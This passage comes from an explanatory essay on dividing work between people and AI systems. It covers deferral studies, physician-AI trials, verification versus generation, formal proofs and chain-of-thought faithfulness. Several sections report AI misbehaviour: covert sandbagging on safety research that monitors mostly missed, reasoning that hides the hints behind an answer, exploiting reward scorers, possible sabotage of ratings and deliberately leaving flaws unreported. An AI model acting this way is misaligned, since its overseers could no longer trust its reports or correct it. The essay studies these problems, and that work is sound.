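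Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with evidence only, to take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But they let people who had taken part before rate again, and those people may have improved with practice. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. When these practised raters were given the hard sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, a negligible difference. Practice may therefore explain much of the two-point gap between 89.3% and 91.3%.

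Showing practised raters the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. By then they could presumably find most of the useful evidence themselves, so the output mainly drew them towards the AI's mistakes. A developer who tested this kind of help on beginners and then left it in place would eventually make the raters less accurate.

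### A wider range of tasks

Fact-checking was a favourable case. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up that Jain led. The questions covered science, long documents, facts and deceptive behaviour by AI agents. The model, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of lay people was right on 49.9%. The best rule for deferring questions to people reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was far too small to distinguish from zero.

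Both conditions were only weakly met here. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and on the deception questions its confidence was no better than chance at separating the two. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect rule for choosing which questions to hand over would therefore have gained nearly 9 points, and the actual rule gained less than a twentieth of that. On the questions where the model was least confident, people scored 28.4% and the model 37.7%. Handing over all of those questions, about an eighth of the test, would have lowered the total by 1.2 points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might do much better than lay people on the science questions.

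They also tried something closer to operator-looping. The model split each of the questions it was least confident about into about nine steps, passed the steps it was unsure of (roughly a fifth) to people, and combined all the answers. Compared with people who answered whole questions unaided, this raised accuracy by 10 points on a fact-finding test, made no difference on the deception questions, and cut accuracy on graduate-level science by 42 points, though the samples were small. When a deception question showed an AI giving gardening advice, the model listed steps about gardening but did not list checking whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people were never given that step.

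### When people have the last word

Most research on human-AI teams uses a different arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's suggestion on every case and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

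That average combines opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same screens, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. If so, people lose the ability to correct the AI as it overtakes them at a task.

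The type of task mattered too. Teams lost accuracy when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) but seemed to gain when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). When the studies were done may also have mattered, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

Newer studies have not confirmed that improvement. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and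 the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

These findings are evidence against giving people the final say on everything, but they provide much less evidence about hand-overs. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision on every case, whereas in the DeepMind hand-over the AI's verdict was final on 85% of sentences. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable effect. In the 2026 update, teams that divided the work did better than teams that did not, though the experiments differed in other ways that could explain this.

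The experiments may also underrate people who work with an AI for a long time. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 review and found that participants typically did about 30 cases in one session and never learned which answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations without such feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, teams tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but this estimate rests on 24 results, and the true effect could easily be zero. No experimenter had varied the feedback, so other differences between studies may explain the gap. Feedback is also slow and scarce for rare steps such as setting a drug's first human dose.

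### Physicians with and without AI

Some of the best comparisons come from medicine, where several trials have tested physicians, physicians with AI, and AI alone on the same cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Access to GPT-4 barely improved their scores, yet GPT-4 alone did far better than they did, and the trial did not test why.

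Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that physicians were using the AI badly. They built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the physician's and commented on the disagreements. In a trial with 70 physicians, it improved on ordinary reference tools. The table compares these two trials with two others, *AI-Based EMG Reporting* (on tests of electrical activity in muscles) and a study of written explanations for end-of-life care. The results go in different directions.

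| Task | Measure | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | Median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | Mean score | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Reports on muscle tests (*AI-Based EMG Reporting*) | Score out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Explaining end-of-life care (*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*) | Share of ratings at 4 or above | 65% | 85% | 53% |

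In Everett and colleagues' trial, better collaboration closed most of the gap between physicians and the AI, but there was no sign that physicians improved on what the AI could do alone. (The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, and neither figure differs significantly from the physicians' scores with AI.) The transcripts also suggested that the AI leaned towards the physician's diagnosis when it saw that diagnosis first, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. This weakens the second of the DeepMind conditions, because two opinions are less useful when one has influenced the other.

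Errors in AI suggestions can also make people perform worse. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians with access to accurate suggestions averaged 84.9%, while those whose suggestions contained planted errors in half of the cases averaged 73.3%.

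The end-of-life task was the only one in which the team did better than both the physicians alone and the AI alone, and it was a writing task in which physicians revised the AI's drafts. On the muscle tests, the AI was much worse than the physicians and did not help them. In diagnosis, AI's advantage over unaided physicians has grown since these trials. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's newest system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

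In the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, or than teams that physicians control, at five basic cognitive tasks, according to a summary by the medical reference service Epocrates. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, notes that two of the four have financial interests in medical AI and that a few recent studies still found physicians equal to or better than AI, for instance on cases with atypical features. A deferral rule should hand such cases to physicians, but it can do so only if the AI can recognise them as atypical.

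### As the hard cases run out

In chess, human help went from decisive to marginal within about two decades. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill was in deciding which positions each program should examine. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly every game ends in a draw.

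The arithmetic behind the change in chess applies elsewhere, though chess suits computers unusually well. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Its deferral rule sends people the 1,000 decisions rated least certain, which include 50 of the errors. The rule is excellent because it catches half of the errors in 1% of the cases. But the system is right on 95% of the cases it hands over. If people are right on 90% of them, the errors in those cases will rise from 50 to 100.

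So as a system improves, people have to be more accurate to be worth asking, even about its hardest cases. They could accept the system's answer unless they are sure it is wrong. That would work if they could recognise the 50 errors, but under the same arrangement DeepMind's raters over-relied on the AI and most teams lost accuracy. Fewer hand-overs will therefore be justified by people's greater accuracy, and a system that keeps handing cases over for reassurance will do worse than one that doesn't.

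These calculations give the system's mistakes and people's mistakes equal weight. If a more capable AI might sabotage the ratings it gives, as Jain and colleagues warn, an operator could still reasonably leave a few vital steps to people, though the loss of accuracy will grow as the system improves.

### Steps that do not depend on being more accurate

Some steps belong with people for other reasons, most clearly those that depend on preferences. Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition more accurate than any AI on questions about what humans want. This is a little too strong, since people misjudge what they will want later, and a system can often predict a familiar choice without asking. The claim holds best in new situations, where a system has no earlier choices to predict from.

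Most real steps mix preferences with facts. In the drug trial, the rules for stopping early depend on how much harm the group will accept, which is a preference, and on how likely each rule is to stop a safe trial by mistake, which is a calculation. The operators can decide how much harm to accept and leave the calculation to the system. But once the system sets safer first doses than the pharmacologist, her accuracy is no longer a reason to give her that step.

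Authority does not depend on accuracy either. A system might predict perfectly that a patient would agree to join the trial and that an ethics committee would approve it, but it would still have neither the patient's consent nor the committee's approval. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the American Medical Association insists in a new framework that doctors remain central to patient care. A professional body has an interest in that conclusion, but somebody does have to answer for the treatment. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, a reply to Emanuel and his co-authors, Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but objects that physicians do much besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients will probably continue to value this other work.

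Local knowledge is a less secure advantage. A nurse may know that half of the trial's patients cannot travel to the clinic every week, which no protocol or laboratory file records. Her advantage lasts only until she gives the system this information, after which it may plan the visits better than she would. For steps like this, a person needs to supply the information, but the system can still do the step. However, the system may not detect that anything is missing, and the nurse may not realise that it lacks the information.

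## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

When a system does a step better than its operators, they can still try to check the result. This helps only if they can check work they could not have produced, or can check it in much less time than they would need to produce it.

Some puzzles are far easier to check than to solve. A person can check a finished sudoku by confirming that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Solving it can mean trying and abandoning many combinations. Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku as one of its first examples of this asymmetry.

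Factorisation shows how much easier checking an answer can be than finding it. Anyone can confirm that 8,633 = 89 × 97 with one multiplication, but finding those factors by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions. As the numbers get longer, the search slows down far more than the multiplication does. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm the factors in a split second, but finding them from the product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this.

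### P versus NP

Complexity theorists, who study how much time problems take to solve, have a precise version of this question. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. It belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check within the same kind of limit. In sudoku on grids of any size, for example, the problem is whether a partly filled grid has a solution, and the evidence is the completed grid.

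Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, meaning that any problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists think that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it, despite a $1 million prize.

Their reasons are weaker than one might expect. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's computer science blog Computational Complexity, reproduced notes from two years earlier on why people believed certain problems were hard. The notes give two main reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for the hardest problems in NP and failed, and a fast algorithm for any one of those would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. For 3SUM, the problem of whether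 any three numbers in a list add up to zero, the only evidence was that people had failed to find a substantially faster algorithm. The best algorithms took about *n*² steps, and most researchers believed no algorithm could get the exponent below 2.

That belief was wrong. In October 2026 Virginia Williams and Josh Alman published an algorithm for 3SUM that takes about *n* to the power 1.9992 steps. The crucial idea came from an Anthropic model. On a list of a million numbers the algorithm saves only about 1%, ignoring constants, but the conjecture had ruled out any such saving.

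Three weeks later, a more important belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was disproved. It concerns the problem 3-SAT, which gives *n* switches and a list of rules, each naming three switch positions and requiring at least one of them. A rule might require switch 1 to be on, switch 4 to be off or switch 7 to be on. A computer can check a proposed setting by going through the rules once, but to find a setting by brute force, it may have to try all 2*ⁿ* combinations. ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed *c* above zero. If *c* were 0.1, for example, every ten extra switches would double the time.

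OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), its algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) time. That exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for any positive constant *c*, the algorithm takes less time than 2 to the power *cn* on large enough problems. Researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems were hard. Those conclusions may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them.

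The refutation does not make any real 3-SAT problem easier. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. P versus NP is still open, but the failure of many clever people to find an answer is clearly weaker evidence that it is hard to find than it seemed before 2026.

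Other results suggest a real gap between checking an answer and producing it. In November 2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each proved VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the permanent, a formula that combines the entries of a square table of numbers. It looks almost the same as the determinant, which computers can calculate quickly, but the proofs show that the permanent can't be calculated quickly using only addition and multiplication.

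In October, OpenAI released a number theory proof that mathematicians had sought for decades. The mathematician Ben Green cut it from eight pages to five, which an expert can read in a few hours. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman said that the existence of such proofs strongly hints that P ≠ NP. It is not a strong hint, because P versus NP concerns the best possible algorithm, and an algorithm did find this proof. The case is better evidence that people can find it much harder to produce a proof than to check one, which is what matters to an operator.

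AI may also make answers easy to find in practice, even if P ≠ NP. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he failed to imagine models finding his proofs for him within five years. He now struggles to name practical problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still need P = NP. People don't check answers any faster, so they have more to check in the same amount of time.

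Membership in NP also guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a sudoku has none. Similarly, one failure proves that a program has a fault, but no single observation can prove that it is free of faults. An operator who wants to know whether a plan is safe usually needs to establish that it has no faults.

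### What a proof checker confirms

A mathematical proof can answer that kind of question because it can cover infinitely many cases at once. A formal proof is written in a language that lets a small program check each step. The most prominent such language is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct.

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The definition of "even" is that a number equals 2 times some whole number. Written out, the proof that *a* + *b* is even whenever *a* and *b* are looks like this:

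| Line of the proof | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|
| *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, for some whole numbers *k* and *m* | This is the definition of "even", applied to *a* and *b* |
| *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* | The line only replaces *a* and *b* with their equals |
| 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*) | This is a law of arithmetic that already has a proof in the library |
| *a* + *b* is even | *k* + *m* is a whole number, so the definition applies, and the line matches the theorem |

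If the third line had 2(*k* × *m*) on the right, the checker would reject it, because no rule turns a sum into a product. A tired reader might well miss the error, but Lean applies the same rules to the last line of a long proof as to the first.

Lean does not check whether the definition is the one people had in mind. Suppose someone leaves out the word "whole" and defines an even number as 2 times any number. Then 3 is even, because it is 2 × 1.5, and Lean will accept a proof that every number is even. A similar problem arises if a theorem contains an assumption that is never true, since anything follows from it. Even standard definitions can surprise a newcomer. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they cannot be negative.

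So people still have to read the definitions and the theorem statement. Szeider did this for the ETH refutation and found that the Lean statement expresses the intended result correctly, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. But a reader who saw "verified in Lean" and quoted the paper's bound would be quoting a bound that Lean had not checked.

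For a long proof, this division of labour saves people a lot of work. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came with a 70-page paper and 73,000 lines of Lean. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that Lean had checked every step, but people still needed to check that the formal theorem matched the one in the paper, with no missing premises or altered definitions. A mathematician can do that without reading most of the Lean code.

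Formal proof used to be too laborious for most research. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes several earlier projects that needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details, including one to satisfy the mathematician Peter Scholze that his own theorem was correct. AI models now write the formal proofs. In September 2026 a group of 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

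Not all AI mathematics comes with such a check. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems on 6 October 2026, only some had Lean proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew a result related to the Hodge conjecture because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that proof checkers catch.

### Knowing that a result is true without knowing why

The release of 6 October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is as hard as solving any problem in NP. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human yet understood it or almost any of the other proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, and she found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

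Three weeks later, she could explain the proof. She had spent nearly all of her time on it, working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. A computer had confirmed the proof before she started, so she spent those weeks understanding it. She then gave talks in which she offered other theorists a "mental map" of the argument and identified the main innovation, a new way of encoding information.

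The ETH refutation needed the same sort of work. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, and the outside experts prepared a clearer one before the release. Within days, two other researchers had published simpler proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discussed an AI proof that went beyond his own 2016 theorem. He presumed it was correct because it supposedly had a Lean formalisation, and added that he would need time to digest it.

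People can also check every step of a proof themselves and still not understand it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked all of it. When his adviser asked for the intuition, he had none. He says he only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

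How much this matters depends on what people want to do next. An engineer who only needs to know that an algorithm is correct can rely on the certificate, but someone who wants to adapt it, or to know which of its assumptions could fail in a new setting, needs to understand why it works. Aaronson argues that if mathematicians understood the ideas in the 372 results, they could use them for all sorts of new things, though he concedes that people could hand that work to AI too. An operator who did so would have a series of certified results but little idea which question to ask next, and choosing the question is one of the steps operator-looping is supposed to leave to people.

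### Tests and specifications

Most software has no proof of correctness, so developers test it by running it on selected inputs and checking the results. Suppose the system planning the drug trial writes a program that turns a patient's weight and kidney function into a dose. If each input is a 32-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possible pairs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years. The group will therefore test a sample. If the program is wrong for one pair in ten million, a million random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time. Random tests would almost certainly miss a fault that somebody had deliberately tied to a single pair.

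A proof would cover all the pairs, but the group would first have to write a specification, a formal statement of the right dose for every weight and every level of kidney function. The proof would not reveal a mistake in the specification, as with the bad definition of "even".

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considers this a serious obstacle. In the discussion of his *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he imagines receiving a large piece of code from a contractor and trying to verify that it does what he wants and has no security holes. He argues that writing down what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. This isn't true of every program. The specification of a sorting program is one sentence (the output contains the same items as the input, in order), and fast sorting programs are much longer. But nobody knows how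 to write a specification for an app that people should find pleasant to use.

Wei gives the example of a large social media site: it takes a team of engineers years to write, but almost anyone can quickly see that it works. A visitor can see this for the functions she would try, but she can't see whether a stranger can read her private messages. Whether a site is easier to check than to build therefore depends on which properties the checker cares about.

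### Work that has no checker

Wentworth's earlier *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) makes a more general argument. In his view, P versus NP gives people the impression that checking is easier than finding because they are thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. The claim is then only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy, which is much less impressive.

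He also gave an example where producing is easier than checking. It is trivial to write a program that halts (eventually stops running), such as one that prints a single word. But no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

Several people objected that this comparison is unfair, because the producer can choose the simplest program that works while the checker has to deal with every program anyone could write. One of them suggested a more instructive example, a number that is the product of two primes. Someone who multiplies 89 by 97 knows that 8,633 is such a number, but a checker who sees only 8,633 has to factorise it. Checking is easy if the producer also supplies the two factors. Similarly, there is no general method for deciding whether a program computes a given function, but a computer can easily check a proof that it does. So people can make checking easier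 by accepting only work that comes with evidence they can check, or by questioning the producer, which theorists call an interactive proof.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday life, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth answered that reviewing is easier only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He wrote that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano pointed out that nobody would feel competent to write them either. He argued that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

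Whether that is enough depends on the consequences of a missed error. A one-in-three chance of detection may keep a contractor honest if the penalty is heavy and the contractor wants future work. It offers little protection against a single irreversible action, such as giving a patient a fatal dose.

Christiano's most useful point was that confirming a flaw can be much easier than finding one. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but when somebody correctly points one out, it is usually easy to confirm. If necessary, the person who found it can demonstrate it by attacking the program. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike bases a method of supervision on this difference. One model writes the code, a second model points out possible bugs, and a person only has to judge whether each bug is real.

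As another participant in the discussion objected, this method does not establish that no bugs are left. If a program has ten serious flaws and the second model has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it will find all ten only about 35% of the time. The person can confirm every flaw on the model's list but cannot tell whether the list is complete. If the model deliberately leaves out a flaw, the person has no claim about it to check.

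Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about what to conclude from the lack of known cases in which a flaw stays hard to recognise after someone points it out. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking code with a hidden malicious function, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they knew where it was. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the cases that matter even if they were common. That makes his position hard to refute, but Christiano suggested looking at fields where the truth eventually comes out, as when somebody exploits a hole in a program. There, researchers can measure how long people take to recognise a flaw and how much expertise they need.

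In his 2024 essay, Wentworth applies the argument to ordinary purchases. If he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he says, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best for him, he writes, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough to tell whether the proof assumes the right ones.

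One person replied that a buyer has limited time, and that a purchase isn't a mistake just because months of research would reveal some possible improvement. When this person learned more about popular products, they usually found clever ideas in them that a buyer would never notice. A simpler objection is that Wentworth would find it far harder to build a better refrigerator than to spot the faults in this one.

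Christiano's examples support the claim that checking is usually easier than producing. This is compatible with the claim that Wentworth's examples support, that checking is often too hard for the person who has to do it. An operator needs to know which is easier when she decides whether to do a step or check it. To decide whether to trust a result, she needs to know whether she can check it well enough, however hard it would have been to produce. In the drug trial, judging whether a blood marker is a good main outcome is easier than discovering the marker, but the group could still get it wrong and not find out for years.

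### Can people check AI's safety research?

The dispute matters most for research on making AI itself safe. Wentworth believes that Christiano expects AI to go well mostly because people will delegate this research to AI systems. He thinks the plan will usually fail because the people delegating don't know what they want or what to look for, so that the research they get back will be flawed in ways they won't notice, like the goods in his house. (He still gives it a significant chance of succeeding.)

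Yudkowsky, who proposed operator-looping, is more pessimistic. Item 30 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) concerns what he calls a pivotal act, an action powerful enough to prevent anyone from building an AI that destroys humanity. If people cannot perform such an act today, he argues, then an AI that plans one must be using facts about the world that people don't know. People who lack those facts cannot work out everything the plan would lead to. If they could fully understand its effects in advance, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field, and too weak to help. He concludes: "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.)

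Elsewhere in the list he compares the problem to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because it relies on physical laws they have never heard of.

The proofs of 2026 refute part of this argument, because they show that people can sometimes check what they could not produce. The proofs rely on ideas that no human had, but people could establish that they were correct, without understanding them, by reading the theorem and letting a computer check the steps. However, a proof checker needs a precise statement, and nobody can write "this plan will leave the world better off" in Lean. Yudkowsky's list also points out that an AI's outputs pass through a huge and only partly understood world before their real consequences appear. His argument is still strong for plans of action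 in that world.

Research differs from action because people can discuss and test a finding before anyone relies on it. Christiano based his reply on this difference in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), treating contributions to safety research as the kind of output that people would need to check. In his experience, research in practically every field is far easier to evaluate than to produce. A visitor from the thirteenth century who could not explain an air conditioner could still switch it on and feel the air.

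Safety research may be harder to check than research in most fields. Yudkowsky complains in the same list that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. The argument between Wentworth and Christiano is some evidence for this, since both are experienced researchers who have read each other's work for years, and they cannot agree on whether research is easy to check. Wentworth puts the chance that Christiano is basically right at approximately zero.

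*Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives a more useful answer because it separates kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. Some work aims to improve a number that anyone can measure, such as a model's score on a test. Ordinary empirical science is harder to judge, but scientists have experiments, replication and long-established standards. Conceptual work includes questions such as how a future system might escape control, or whether an argument that a system is safe holds. It has no number to measure and no decisive experiment, and Carlsmith considers it the hardest to evaluate. He thinks that much safety research is empirical and that people can evaluate it about as well as other sciences, so AI could do a great deal of that research first, and the results might help people judge the rest.

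That order of work is sensible, but the two kinds of research are hard to separate. Suppose an AI system develops a method for detecting lies in other models and shows that it works on 50 of today's models. Other researchers can repeat the experiment to confirm the result. But safety depends on whether the method will also work on a more capable model that knows about it, which is partly a conceptual question.

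Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Inspecting the output can reveal errors in the delivered work, but it reveals much less about work the system could have done and didn't. OpenAI's *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks* (November 2026) reported that one of the company's models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with such a model's report if every experiment in it was sound but the model had left out the one that would have exposed a problem.

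## Does the reasoning an AI shows reveal how it reached its answer?

An operator who wants to inspect how a model reached an answer can read its chain of thought, the text it writes along the way. How much she learns depends on whether the steps are valid, whether she can follow them, and whether they produced the answer. Researchers call this last property faithfulness, and Yudkowsky's legibility condition is of little use without it.

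A chain of thought can be valid and easy to follow without being faithful. Suppose a model answers 398 when a user asks for 17 × 24. The user asks again and adds, "I think it's 408, but I'm not sure." The model now writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68, and that the total is 408. These steps are correct and easy to check, but the user's remark changed the answer, and the model doesn't mention it. If the user had suggested 418, the model might have written 17 × 4 = 78 to reach that total.

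*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) builds test cases in almost this way. The researchers took questions that a model had got wrong, added a tentative hint that gave the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They rejected only three cases because the model admitted deferring to the hint.

Someone who only wants to confirm that 408 is correct can check the multiplication without asking whether the reasoning shown is faithful. Faithfulness matters when they want to predict what the system will do next time, or to treat its answer as a second opinion. If the drug-trial system recommends a blood marker because the clinician's first message favoured one, its written arguments may be sound, but its agreement with the clinician is not independent support.

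### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Developers can reward a model for its final answer (outcome supervision) or for each step towards it (process supervision). Outcome supervision takes little work when a program can compare the answer with a key, but it also rewards a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. Process supervision needs somebody to judge every step.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, compared process and outcome supervision on school maths problems in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. The final answers were about equally accurate either way, and outcome supervision needed less labelling. However, the researchers needed process supervision, or a model that imitated it, to get correct reasoning steps. In their best system, 3.4% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a reasoning error, compared with 14.0%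 in the best earlier work.

Judging individual steps also improved the answers on competition problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model (a model that scores solutions) on 800,000 human labels of individual steps. They then used it to choose the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. Its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers.

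The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning of its R1 model (2025) mainly by rewarding correct final answers. It listed reward models that score each step among its unsuccessful attempts. The company found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was right, and models learned to exploit the scorer. Later that year, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, it brought back part of the idea for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to check against an answer key. A second model grades the whole proof for rigour, and that grade determines the reward for the model that wrote the proof.

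Supervising a model's reasoning steps does not make them faithful, because a grader will give the 17 × 24 calculation full marks whatever prompted the model to write it. It also trains the chain of thought directly, which could make the text a worse guide to the model's real reasons. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, leaves open the possibility that process supervision is the right choice even if it has this effect.

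### Planting a hint

Nobody can directly observe which considerations produced an answer, so researchers introduce a known one. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. Then they count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training rewarded a model for using hints, it used them more but mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

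*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. Five of the hints were written remarks, and they changed the model's answer to the one hinted at in 10,276 cases. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation between models.

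| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
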